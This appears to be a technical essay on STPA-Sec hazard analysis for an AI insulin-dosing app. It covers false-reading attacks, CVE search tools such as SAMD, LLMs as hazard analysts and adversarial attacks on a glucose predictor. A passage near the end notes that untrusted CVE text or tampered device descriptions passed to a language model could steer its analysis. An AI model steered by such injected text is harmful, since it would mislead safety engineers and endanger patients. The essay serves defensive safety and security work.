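FMEA and fault trees, even when they include attackers, describe an accident as a series of events, each causing the next. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which an accident happens because the system's controls did not keep its behaviour within safe limits. This can happen when a part breaks, but also when every part does what its designers intended and the combination is dangerous.

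The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs normally produced a false touchdown signal, but the software's requirements did not mention this. The software treated the signal as a landing and switched the engines off about 40 metres above the surface. A false glucose reading works in the same way, except that an attacker causes the false signal.

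Leveson and Thomas overstate their case when they claim that methods which break a system into parts cannot identify such causes. The rules for fault trees let an analyst assume that a working part passes a fault along, so a tree for the lander could have included "legs signal touchdown while unfolding". Their better argument is that analysing parts separately gives reliable results only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together and there are no feedback loops. The glucose system is a feedback loop, and an analyst has to cut it to draw a fault tree.

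STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure based on STAMP for finding hazards. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, adapted it to attacks and called the result STPA-Sec. They wanted security teams to concentrate less on threats and more on the features of a system that let a threat cause a loss. They made the same argument a year later in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory*. Leveson (2020) has since argued that security should cover more than protecting information and keeping intruders out.

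STPA and STPA-Sec both have four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions and works out what could cause them.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

A *loss* is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, so the term covers more than harm to a patient. Two losses are enough for the glucose system:

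- L-1: The patient dies or is injured.
- L-2: Someone obtains the patient's private health data.

The analyst then lists the hazards and links each one to a loss:

- H-1: The system gives insulin when the patient's glucose is low or about to become low. [L-1]
- H-2: The system leaves high glucose untreated for hours. [L-1]
- H-3: The system reveals meals, doses or readings to someone who has no right to see them. [L-2]

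Leveson and Thomas advise keeping this list to about seven to ten hazards and describing the whole system in each one. "Sensor reads too high" doesn't belong on it, because it is one possible cause of H-1, and an analyst who starts from one cause may overlook the others. They also warn against the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the point of the list is to say what unsafe means. (In STPA-Sec, analysts often call these states "vulnerabilities", but that word also means a flaw in a device, so "hazard" is clearer here.)

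The control structure shows who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The glucose system has three controllers:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Sets the target range and the dose limits | Glucose history, what the patient reports |
| Patient | Stops or changes a dose | Dose on the screen, finger-prick results, symptoms |
| App with prediction model | Orders insulin from the pump | Sensor readings, typed meals and doses, pump's delivery record |

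The pump is the *actuator*, the part that carries out the app's command, and the patient's glucose is the process under control. In *SAM*, Hallajiyan, Dharmalingam and colleagues offer a template for medical devices that also treats the learned component as the controller. They based it on the descriptions of 20 authorised devices, and an analyst adds or removes boxes to suit the product. A heart-rhythm analyser, for example, has no actuator, because a doctor acts on its output.

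Thomas (2024) describes a controller as having a *process model*, which is its current estimate of the state of the process, and a control algorithm, which chooses a command based on that estimate. According to *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, accidents often occur when the process model is incorrect. In the glucose system, the prediction model supplies the estimate and the dose calculation is the control algorithm. A misprediction is therefore an incorrect process model, and even a faultless dose calculation will turn it into a dangerous command. Describing the two parts separately is more informative than drawing the controller as a single box in a data-flow diagram.

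Drawing the feedback also shows where a safeguard has to go. In Hallajiyan and colleagues' diagram of the d-Nav system, a connected glucose meter sends its readings to the meter company's server, which passes them to the server that runs the model. Because the readings reach the model without going through the phone, a plausibility check would have to run on the server rather than in the phone app.

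### Four ways for an insulin order to be unsafe

A control action is unsafe only in a particular context. An order for insulin is correct treatment at 250 mg/dL and dangerous at 65. For each command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | App orders no insulin while glucose stays above 250 mg/dL | H-2 |
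| Given | App orders insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | App orders insulin for a meal an hour before the patient eats | H-1 |
| Kept up too long or stopped too soon | App keeps the pump's background flow of insulin running while glucose falls towards 70 mg/dL | H-1 |

An FMEA team working from a parts list could easily miss the early mealtime dose, because the amount is right and nothing has failed. The table does not yet list causes, so it applies equally to accidents and attacks.

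Sometimes the controller is the patient. A d-Nav user, for example, reads the dose the app recommends and sets the pump. The analyst would then consider the same four possibilities for "patient sets the pump". The scenarios would include a patient who trusts a wrong recommendation, and the requirements could include telling the patient which readings the recommendation was based on.

### The causes of one unsafe order

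In the last step, the analyst looks for the causes of each unsafe control action, and also for ways in which a safe command could still end in a loss. The guide words direct attention to four places in the loop. For an order at low glucose, or an overdose despite a correct order, they might lead to these scenarios:

| Place in the loop | By accident | By attack |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Model mispredicts from true readings because the patient is unlike those in the training data | Attacker changes the patient's dose settings on the server |
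| Feedback | Sensor drifts and reads too high | Attacker replaces readings on the Bluetooth link |
| Path from app to pump | Pump receives the same order twice after the connection drops | Attacker connects to the pump and orders a dose |
| Process under control | Patient skips the meal that the dose was for | Forged message persuades the patient to inject extra insulin |

In the last two rows, the app's order may have been correct. An attack on the pump would bypass the model, so making the model more robust would not prevent it. Mitra and colleagues describe a recall of more than 64,000 insulin pumps because an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly, change the settings and control insulin delivery.

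False data injection appears in the table as corrupted feedback. The full scenario might read: "The patient's glucose is 65 mg/dL. An attacker on the Bluetooth link replaces the readings with values that climb to 190 over two hours. The app accepts them because each value is possible and the rise is gradual. The model predicts 195, and the app orders insulin to bring it down."

The loop also shows that the attacker has to keep replacing readings until it is too late to stop the dose, because the insulin lowers the patient's glucose further and a true reading would reveal this. The company can therefore look for feedback that does not travel over the same link, such as a finger-prick test with a separate meter.

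Sensor drift and the attack corrupt the same feedback, which Young and Leveson see as a reason to protect the loop without first listing every threat. A company that stops its app from relying on a single sensor reduces both risks. But a safeguard such as the plausibility check can work much better against accidents than against attackers, so the analyst should write separate scenarios for drift and the attack, and state in the attack scenario what the attacker can read and change.

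### Requirements that a tester can check

The analyst turns each hazard into a *constraint* by stating the opposite. H-1 becomes "The system must not give insulin when the patient's glucose is low or about to become low." Leveson and Thomas recommend leaving solutions out at this stage so that the team does not settle on one too early. They also recommend writing constraints for what should happen if the hazard occurs anyway.

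A tester cannot check this constraint as it stands, because the app never knows the patient's true glucose, only what the sensor and the patient report. The scenarios help the analyst divide it into requirements with a definite pass or fail. The numbers here are invented, and "correction insulin" means insulin that the app orders to lower high glucose, as opposed to insulin for a meal:

| Requirement | Test |
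|---|---|
| The app shall use a sensor reading only if it can verify that the patient's own sensor sent it and that the reading is new. | Send 1,000 forged readings and 1,000 copies of old readings from another transmitter. The app uses none of them. |
| Between finger-prick tests, the app shall order no more correction insulin than the clinician's limit for that patient. | Set the limit to 0.5 units. Keep a simulated patient at 65 mg/dL while the readings climb to 190 over two hours. The app orders at most 0.5 units and then asks for a finger-prick test. |
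| If a finger-prick result is below 70 mg/dL, the app shall stop the pump and warn the patient within one minute. | Enter a result of 65 while the pump is delivering insulin and the sensor reads 190. The pump stops and the warning appears in time. |

The app can verify where a reading came from only if the sensor attaches proof, such as a digital signature, so this requirement depends on the sensor company. The app's maker can't change the sensor but can refuse to support models that lack this feature, which would reduce the number of devices its customers can use.

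The limit on correction insulin applies whatever the cause of a high reading, so it works against drift, an attack on the link and some errors in the model. However, a patient whose glucose really is high at three in the morning would have to wake up and take a test or go without further treatment. An attacker who controlled the phone could also remove the limit. A limit inside the pump would be safer, but it would again require another company's cooperation.

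### The phone's data and a version based on data flows

An attacker who only reads meals and doses on the phone does not change any command or feedback. None of the four kinds of unsafe control action describes this, so an analyst who follows the guide words closely may miss it. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2021) consider this a general weakness of STPA-Sec. In *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, they object that the method does not examine the channels that carry commands and leaves out data with no part in the control loop.

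Their variant, STPA-DFSec, replaces the control structure with a diagram of functions that receive, process and send data. For each function, the analyst considers what happens if it does not run, runs under the wrong conditions or takes too long. The cause may lie in the function itself, its inputs, the way other software calls it, the computing resources it needs or the links it uses. For the glucose system, one function would be "store meals and doses on the phone", and an insecure behaviour would be "another app can read the stored data".

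Yu and colleagues tried both methods on a smartphone key for a car. STPA-Sec produced the broad scenario that someone maliciously modifies the phone's software. STPA-DFSec divided this into three: an attacker skips the encryption but reports success, replaces the key with a forged one, or alters the algorithm. A programmer would find these easier to act on. STPA-Sec, however, keeps track of what the data is for, which matters when the analyst has to explain why a wrong glucose value is worse than a wrong screen colour.

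The trial doesn't fully support their criticism. In their own STPA-Sec analysis, they found that an account name and password could leak while the phone registered with the server, and one of the scenarios was eavesdropping on the connection. They found the leak because they had listed the loss of sensitive information at the start. An analyst of the glucose system who includes L-2 and H-3 could find similar leaks in the same way. The example was also small, and the people who designed the new method carried out both analyses.

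The analysis so far finds the leak but does not connect it to an overdose. H-3 is linked only to L-2, a loss of privacy, so the company might treat it as a minor problem, as it did with the phone row in the FMEA. But Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment, and an attacker who can also alter readings is such a condition. The analyst can therefore write "[L-1, L-2]" after H-3. Yu and colleagues do something similar with their car key, linking unencrypted data both to a leak and to a stranger controlling the doors. The analyst still has to notice the connection, but the notation has a place to record it.

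### Including the training of the model

The control structure so far begins when the patient switches the system on, by which time the model already exists. Qi and colleagues surveyed the use of STPA for systems with learned components and introduced an adaptation called DeepSTPA. Mitra and colleagues, who leave DeepSTPA out of their own work, say it analyses failures over the life cycle of a machine-learning model, including its training.

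An analyst can apply the same idea to the glucose system by adding a control loop above the existing ones. The controller is the app company, which chooses the training data, retrains the model and releases new versions. Its feedback consists of test results and records from patients' phones. The four ways for a command to go wrong apply here too:

- The company does not retrain the model after adding support for a sensor with different errors.
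- The company releases a new version that has learned from corrupted data.
- The company releases a new version before testing how it responds to false readings.
- The company keeps an old version in use after finding that it is easy to fool.

The two loops also affect each other. If the company retrains the model on readings from patients' phones, an attacker's false readings become part of the training data. An attack on one patient's dose could then change predictions for others. Keeping suspicious readings out of the training data would address this, but an analyst who looked only at the system in use would have no reason to require it.

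Adding the training process to the analysis helps explain how a model could learn to make wrong predictions, but not how a particular model will respond to false readings. Gomola and Utne (2024) note in *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* that engineers can model the internal workings of most of an autonomous ship's software, but can do so only to a limited extent for a neural network.

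### No probabilities, and little help with priorities

STPA-Sec produces scenarios without estimating how likely they are. Leveson and Thomas defend this choice by arguing that assigning a probability to an event requires assuming that it follows a statistical pattern, and that software and people don't meet that assumption. They also mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected one type of malfunction once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

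The argument is persuasive for attacks, but a company that can afford five safeguards still has to choose them from a longer list. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they lead to. That would separate a privacy problem from a fatal one, but it would rank all four unsafe control actions in the insulin table equally, because they all lead to L-1.

Yu and colleagues accept that the lack of ranking is a limitation and suggest rating the scenarios with another method, such as CVSS, but that brings back the problem of combined flaws. To compare the risk from attacks with the risk from sensor errors, an analyst has to build a fault tree from the scenarios.

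### Long lists from a small diagram

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can have 20 × 4 = 80 unsafe control actions. With four types of scenario for each, that makes 320 scenarios. They describe the growth as potentially exponential, but in this calculation it is proportional, since doubling the number of control actions doubles the number of scenarios. Even so, someone has to write and review all 320 and update them whenever the design changes.

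Adding detail to the diagram makes this worse. Gomola and Utne warn that a control structure can become unmanageable when it includes software in detail, and they find that the standard method gives little guidance on software failures. Their version uses separate diagrams for how the software is built and how it behaves while running.

Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a few abstract boxes and adding detail only where needed. They also report that STPA has taken much less time and money than the older methods in comparisons, although they are promoting a method they helped develop. Starting with so few boxes should help with the glucose system, because the analyst can write one scenario for "false reading reaches the model" and divide it by sensor type later, instead of writing it nine times for nine monitors.

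### The team and the missing arrow

The results also depend on who draws the diagram. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove an analysis complete, and that completeness usually depends on the analyst's knowledge and experience. Hallajiyan and colleagues describe searching for scenarios by hand as slow and error-prone because it requires knowledge of medicine, security and machine learning.

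Young and Leveson intend STPA-Sec for a team that includes security specialists, people who operate the system and experts in its field. For example, a diabetes nurse might think of the skipped meal and a radio engineer of the replayed reading. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that a reviewer can find gaps. Two teams that start from the same diagram should then get more similar results.

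STPA-Sec cannot help with a device missing from the diagram, such as the pump's remote controller, because the guide words apply only to arrows that the analyst has drawn. Leveson and Thomas recommend a boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. The app's maker has some control over another company's glucose sensor because it decides which sensors the app will accept. That is a good reason to put the sensor inside the boundary, although a strict reading of the recommendation could exclude it.

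### From corrupted feedback to a real device

An analyst could write the scenario "attacker replaces readings on the Bluetooth link" without knowing whether anyone can do this to a particular glucose monitor. The analyst could write the same sentence about a monitor with no encryption and about one that signs every reading. The four steps don't require the analyst to look up known flaws.

The method's supporters see this independence from known attacks as an advantage, because a list of known flaws soon goes out of date, while a system that tolerates false feedback is safer against attacks nobody has invented yet. Yu and colleagues compare this to reinforcing a castle's walls regardless of who the enemy is. They add that fixing one weakness in the system can reduce the risk from several threats.

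The castle comparison works best for someone who controls the whole system. The app's maker can limit correction insulin whatever the sensor does, but it can't repair the sensor's Bluetooth link or the patient's router. It has to decide which of nine monitors to support, which software versions to refuse and which warnings to give patients. Those decisions depend on the flaws in particular products, so the analyst has to compare each scenario with what researchers and manufacturers have reported about the devices involved.

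## Finding attack paths with vulnerability databases and language models

The analyst can search public catalogues for known flaws in the monitor, the phone and the router to judge whether an attacker could replace readings on the Bluetooth link. These catalogues list many flaws. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of 966 medical devices that found 993 vulnerabilities, 160 of which had publicly available exploits. The analyst has to work out which flaws let an attacker change a model's input, and how the changed input could hurt a patient.

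Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the University of Virginia, with colleagues elsewhere, have built three tools to help: MedAIScout, SAM and SAMD.

### Software that leaves the scenarios to the analyst

Older STPA software mostly helps with record-keeping. A-STPA and its successor XSTAMPP let the analyst draw a control structure and link unsafe control actions to hazards. SafetyHAT is a similar tool for transport, with guide words for that field. All three cover only accidents, and the analyst writes the scenarios. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that several general systems-engineering tools also support STPA.

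Two other programs cover attacks. WebSTAMP gives the analyst guiding questions, and researchers have tried it on a system that monitors glucose and pumps insulin. SOT, which is for aircraft systems, suggests scenarios based on earlier analyses. Both still rely on the user's own knowledge of vulnerabilities, as Mitra and colleagues point out, so an analyst won't learn about an unfamiliar flaw from either one.

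### MedAIScout and SAM

*MedAIScout*, by Dharmalingam and Mitra, covers attacks on the model. The tool infers what type of model a device probably uses from a description of the device, relying on research about similar devices if the manufacturer hasn't specified the type. It then searches for published attacks on that type of model. A language model separates attacks on a model in use from attacks on its training data.

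The tool found relevant attacks for four of the five authorised devices tested. For the One Drop glucose monitoring system, it found a paper in which an attacker changes readings at mealtimes by breaking into the radio link between the meter and the controller. The paper also proposes a detection method that the manufacturer could use.

SAM (2024) combines the template control structure and the two questionnaires with a search of the CVE catalogue. Hallajiyan and colleagues tested it on d-Nav and on ABMD, which measures bone density from CT scans. SAM extracted each device's function and data format in a few seconds, compared with about two hours by hand, but could not identify the type of model in either product. The search returned 593 records for d-Nav's Wi-Fi connection alone and 541 for ABMD's Ethernet connection.

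They then had three language models write one attack scenario for each device. They checked the steps by hand and judged 84% to 96% of them correct, depending on the model and the device.

Llama 3's text for the d-Nav scenario was plausible but contained a mistake. The search had found a published attack called *model inversion*, in which an attacker uses a model to infer private details about a person. Llama 3 described it as a way to make the model predict the wrong dose. An attacker can do that without model inversion, by giving the model false glucose readings.

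### How SAMD works

SAM left the analyst with hundreds of records to sort. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) automates the sorting as well. The analyst supplies the control structure, a description of the device, and the type of model with a known attack on it. The tool then works in three stages.

**Identifying technologies.** Two programs, GLiNER and GPT-4o, search the device's FDA documents and user guides for the technical details that SAM's second questionnaire covers, such as communication protocols, firmware and hardware. The tool deletes every term that does not appear word for word in the documents, which removes names the programs invented. For the glucose system, the remaining terms would include Bluetooth and Wi-Fi.

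The tool searches the CVE catalogue for each technology and keeps the ten newest records. It then gives GPT-4o each record with the device's description and prompts it for a yes-or-no answer on whether the flaw could plausibly let an attacker insert, change or fake the data that the machine-learning component uses.

For each relevant record, GPT-4o describes an attack in five stages: reconnaissance, gaining access, privilege escalation (getting more rights on a system), attack execution and impact. Its instructions limit it to short, general steps without attack code. In one scenario for IDx-DR, the attacker enters the local network, takes control of an image-viewing program and alters the image data, causing the software to assess the eye disease incorrectly. The manufacturer could respond by requiring proof of where each image came from, or by telling clinics not to use that program.

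The fixed stages make scenarios easy to compare, but they don't suit every attack. Someone who imitates a glucose sensor's radio signal may not need extra rights on any system, yet GPT-4o has to write something under "privilege escalation". GPT-4o is also instructed to show how the flaw can mislead the model, not to judge whether the attack would work. The yes-or-no filter or a person has to make that judgement.

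### The test on five devices

Hallajiyan and colleagues ran SAMD on five authorised devices. The last column of this table comes from the percentages they report:

| Device | Technologies found | Records selected | Records confirmed by hand | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav (insulin doses) | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| ABMD (bone density) | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| IDx-DR (eye disease) | 11 | 22 | 17 | 13 |
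| KIDScore D3 (embryo selection) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs (pulse and breathing from video) | 5 | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **30** | **57** | **36** | **32** |

The tool found all 30 technologies that the documents mentioned, but none of the documents mentioned firmware, and only IDx-DR's named any hardware. A search for d-Nav would therefore miss a flaw in a glucose meter's firmware unless the manufacturer supplied the details.

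The filter selected 57 of 165 records, and the researchers confirmed 36 of these as relevant to false data injection, a precision of 63.2%. The other 21 were false alarms. For d-Nav, the device closest to the glucose system, five of the nine selected records were false alarms.

To find out how many relevant records the filter had missed, the researchers checked a random 22 of the 108 it had rejected. None was relevant, and they report 100% recall in the sample. But if 12 of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of 22 would have missed all 12 about 5% of the time, so at the 95% confidence level, recall could be as low as 36/48, or 75%. That figure covers only the 165 records that the search returned.

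The reported accuracy of the scenarios, 95.3%, is the average of the five devices' scores. KIDScore D3's single scenario therefore counts as much as all 17 for IDx-DR, the only device with errors. Across all five devices, 32 of the 36 scenarios were correct, or 89%.

GPT-4o wrote scenarios only for the 36 records that a person had confirmed as relevant. An analyst who skipped that check would get 57 scenarios, including 21 for irrelevant records. If the 36 relevant records gave the same results as in the test, only 32 of the 57 scenarios (56%) would be both relevant and correct.

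Two newer language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the scenarios, and a scenario counted as correct only if both accepted every step. They checked the text for consistency with the device's description and the CVE record, but nobody tried the attacks on a device. In the IDx-DR example, GPT-4o wrote that the clinic's system uses the vulnerable image viewer. The researchers describe the viewer only as compatible, so an analyst would have to ask clinics whether they have it.

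People checked five scenarios by hand, one per device, to choose between three language models. GPT-4o got 96.2% of the steps right, GPT-4 94.4% and Llama 3 93.6%, a small difference for so few scenarios. The CVE records used in this check dated from 2019 to 2024, while 35 of the 36 in the main test were from 2025. One scenario also paired IDx-DR's Linux operating system with a flaw in Windows.

The speed figures also need a correction. The researchers estimate that the tool takes 5 seconds to assess a record and 12 seconds to write a scenario. IDx-DR had 54 records, of which the tool selected 22, so the total should be 54 × 5 + 22 × 12 = 534 seconds, or about nine minutes. They report about three, though sending several requests at once might explain the difference. They estimate that a person needs 5.5 hours for the same work, so the tool is much faster either way. A person still has to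 check the 22 selected records, which adds 44 minutes at their rate of two minutes each, and then read the scenarios.

### Flaws that the search leaves out

Ten records are a small share of the catalogue's entries for a common technology, less than 2% of the 593 that SAM had found for Wi-Fi. Older flaws can matter more, because patients keep phones and routers for years and may not install updates. The 2019 Windows 7 flaw that Microsoft did not plan to fix would drop off the list as soon as ten newer Windows records appeared. An analyst can raise the limit or search for the exact product and version. The narrower search avoids the many new "Wi-Fi" records that concern equipment no patient owns.

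The catalogue also contains only reported flaws. If a search finds nothing for a new glucose monitor, the monitor may be secure, or nobody may have examined it yet.

A more serious gap is that the yes-or-no filter's instructions require GPT-4o to reject any flaw that only discloses information. SAMD would therefore discard the leak of meals and doses on the patient's phone. SAMD also bases each scenario on a single flaw. Hallajiyan and colleagues listed simultaneous attacks at several points as future work for SAM, but SAMD doesn't include them. It therefore repeats the mistake in the phone row of the FMEA worksheet.

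This would be fairly easy to fix. The filter could put disclosure flaws on a second list, and the tool could write a scenario for each pair of flaws. A 40-row worksheet has 780 pairs of rows, and a language model that takes 12 seconds per scenario could draft them all in 2.6 hours. Most of the scenarios would be useless, and someone would have to sort them, but the phone and the sensor would at least appear in the same scenario.

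Although Hallajiyan and colleagues present SAMD as a tool for STPA-Sec, much of it would work with other methods. Its instructions to GPT-4o don't include any unsafe control actions, and the control structure mainly supplies the data flow. An analyst could enter the selected records in the vulnerability column of an extended FMEA, or use them as steps in an attack tree. The researchers did not run an FMEA or a fault tree on the five devices, so their results don't show that STPA-Sec finds attacks that the older methods miss.

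### Language models as hazard analysts

GPT-4o was already an old model when SAMD came out in 2026, and a newer one might do better. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared it with four other models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The software used in the study creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the language model has to fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, compared with 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. These counts measure how thorough the models were but not whether their entries were correct, and a longer list takes more time to review.

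Instructions also made a large difference. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations or overconfident conclusions. Adding 21 rules specific to safety analysis raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no measurable effect.

They also treat the analysis tool as a system that can fail or be attacked. For example, someone could tamper with the device description to steer the analysis. SAMD is similarly exposed because it passes text from CVE records, which many outside people contribute, directly to a language model. Tetteh and colleagues recommend treating such text as untrusted and recording which model and instructions produced each result.

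The best results for language models doing STPA call for some caution. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o analyse an aircraft's wheel brakes, using an example from the *STPA Handbook*. Reviewers rated 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 scenarios as correct and useful. But the researchers had also given it hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the scenarios were about those, including one about a satellite that could not collect scientific data. The reviewers accepted all 22, which leaves 27 useful scenarios about the aircraft. The handbook is public, so GPT-4o may also have seen the example in training. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which about half of the output or less was correct.

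Their second test may be more useful for the glucose system. They asked the model whether each of 75 pairs of hazards and losses belonged together. The model found every link given in the handbook and some that the handbook omits, such as the link between exposing a bystander to radiation and injuring that person. It also suggested some links that reviewers would probably reject. An analyst could ask whether the data leak (H-3) and injury to the patient (L-1) belong together, the link that is easy to miss.

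Rating risks seems harder for language models than listing them. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, hazard analyses from the car industry, all involving a car that accelerates or applies driving force when it should not. The models had to rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily the driver could prevent it. A table in the car safety standard ISO 26262 converts these ratings into a safety level.

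The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 at assigning safety levels, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. A simple set of fixed rules scored 0.171. When asked to write out their reasoning, the models wrongly placed 41.0% of hazards in the category that needs no special safety measures, up from 14.9%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are better at describing hazards, but the models' scores only partly support this. The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but the best score for explaining how the accident happens was 0.200 out of 1. They often left out details such as a downhill road or the distance to the next car. In the glucose system, a similar omission would be leaving out whether the patient has eaten.

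The study covers one type of malfunction and no attacks, so the scores may not apply to medical security. It is still a good reason not to let a language model fill in the severity and occurrence columns of an FMEA. A bad suggestion for a new row wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but a score that is too low can remove a real danger from the company's list of priorities.

### From a list of flaws to decisions about monitors

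For the nine compatible glucose monitors, the company can sort the results by what it is able to do about each flaw:

| What the search finds | What the app company can do |
|---|---|
| Flaw lets an attacker change readings, no update available | Stop supporting the monitor until there is one |
| Same flaw, but an update fixes it | Accept only monitors with the updated firmware |
| Flaw only reveals data | Check whether it makes another attack easier |
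| No known flaw | Support the monitor, keep the limit on correction insulin, and search again regularly |

The first row is not a rare case. Of the 36 records that Hallajiyan and colleagues confirmed, 14 had no patch, and three of those had severe or critical ratings in the CVE catalogue. But dropping a monitor also affects patients who rely on it, so the company needs to know how much harm the flaw could do. The generated scenarios are vague about this. In Hallajiyan and colleagues' d-Nav example, the attack was supposed to cause low glucose, but Llama 3 wrote that the wrong dose could make the patient's glucose either too low or too high, and gave no dose or glucose level.

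## Estimating what a misprediction does to the patient

To decide whether a flaw is serious enough to stop using a glucose monitor, the company needs to know how low a patient's glucose could fall and how long it would stay there. A false reading harms the patient only if the model mispredicts, the app turns the prediction into a dose, the pump delivers it, and the patient's body responds badly enough. The error can shrink or grow at each step.

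### The 2024 glucose experiment

The simulation by Elnawawy and colleagues covers the step from a false reading to a misprediction. It used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a series of measurements in order. The model's developers had trained one version for each patient and one on all patients' data.

The six patients' data came from the 2020 part of the public OhioT1DM dataset. Over eight weeks, each patient contributed about 10,000 sets of measurements for training and 2,500 for testing, taken roughly five minutes apart, so the test data cover about nine days per patient. The dataset also includes finger-prick results, insulin doses, carbohydrates, heart rate and sleep.

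Before the attack, the seven versions of the model had an average error of about 18 mg/dL, and the worst had an error of about 21. The researchers then altered the sensor readings with a general-purpose attack tool, which kept every false reading in the high range (above 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or 180 after a meal). An attack succeeded if the model then predicted high glucose:

| True glucose | Patient state | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
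|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The four highest rates came from the same patient. The attacks after meals caused larger errors than the fasting attacks but succeeded less often.

### What the success rates measure

The model was a public substitute, so the percentages do not apply directly to any product. Even for this model, they are hard to interpret without a comparison. The simplest way to predict glucose is to repeat the latest reading. If an attacker forces that reading above 125, this method predicts high glucose every time. The attack on the LSTM succeeded in 67.4% of cases, so the LSTM was fairly resistant by comparison, presumably because its other inputs kept the prediction lower.

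Any useful predictor has to follow its sensor to some extent. The experiment therefore shows that the glucose system depends on accurate readings, but provides much less evidence about whether learning from data makes it more vulnerable to false ones. To test that, the analyst could feed the same false readings to the LSTM and to a simple formula that extends the recent trend. If the LSTM's predictions were much higher, the extra error would come from the learned model.

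Some of the successes may not be due to the attack, because a model with a typical error of 18 mg/dL will sometimes predict more than 125 for a patient whose glucose will reach 120. The analyst should subtract those cases.

The experiment also stops at the prediction and includes no dose, pump or body. Elnawawy and colleagues warn of a potentially fatal overdose, which is a reasonable inference from the size of the errors, but they did not measure one.

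### Why a fooled component may not cause an accident

The same gap exists in driving. Suppose an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign so that a car's object detector, the learned component that finds signs in camera images, misses it in 90% of frames. A test of the detector alone would report a 90% success rate. But the car sees the sign many times on the way. If it has 30 frames in which to notice the sign, needs only three detections to start braking, and misses each frame independently, it will fail to brake in time about 41% of the time. If one detection is enough, the figure is 4%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

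Misses are unlikely to be independent, because the effect of a sticker depends on distance and angle. Suppose the camera can first make out the sign from 60 metres:

- One attack hides the sign until the car is 10 metres away, which is 83% of the approach. At 54 kilometres per hour, the car is then too close to stop.
- Another attack hides the sign from 55 metres onwards, which is 92% of the approach. If the software remembers a sign it has already seen, the car stops normally.

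The second attack does better in a test of the detector but has no effect on the car. An analyst who enters the success rate from a detector test in a fault tree as the probability of a crash could therefore be wrong in either direction. To find out what the car does, somebody has to run the detector together with the software that tracks objects, plans the route and applies the brakes.

In the glucose system, errors can also add up, because two hours of false predictions can lead to several doses that are all active at once.

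### From the prediction to the dose

A simple rule for correcting high glucose subtracts a target from the predicted value and divides the result by the patient's *correction factor*, the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers that patient's glucose. With a target of 110 mg/dL and a correction factor of 50 (both illustrative), the doses are:

| Predicted glucose | Correction dose |
|---|---|
| 126 mg/dL | 0.3 units |
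| 195 mg/dL | 1.7 units |
| 300 mg/dL | 3.8 units |

For a fasting patient, the experiment counts all three predictions as equal successes, although the last leads to about 12 times as much insulin as the first. A real app would also subtract insulin still active from earlier doses. The analyst therefore needs to run each predicted value through the company's own dose calculation.

### Simulating the patient's body

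Nobody can ethically test an insulin overdose on a patient, so researchers use a *virtual patient*, a set of equations for how glucose responds to insulin and food. In a *closed-loop simulation*, a simulated sensor measures the virtual patient's glucose, the controller uses the reading to set the insulin dose, and the insulin changes the glucose that the sensor measures next. The analyst can alter the readings before they reach the controller and see how the true glucose changes.

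Zhou, Ren and Kouzel (2022), in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, built a free system of this kind. (An artificial pancreas is a glucose sensor, a controller and an insulin pump working together.) It combines two simulators, Glucosym and UVA-Padova, with two insulin controllers and a program that injects faults. In Glucosym, this equation describes the rate at which glucose G changes:

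dG/dt = −(GEZI + I) × G + EGP + R

EGP is the glucose that the body itself releases, and R is the glucose that arrives from meals. GEZI is the rate at which the body removes glucose without the help of insulin, and I is the additional effect of insulin. If the patient isn't eating and the pump runs steadily, glucose settles where the gains and losses balance:

G = EGP / (GEZI + I)

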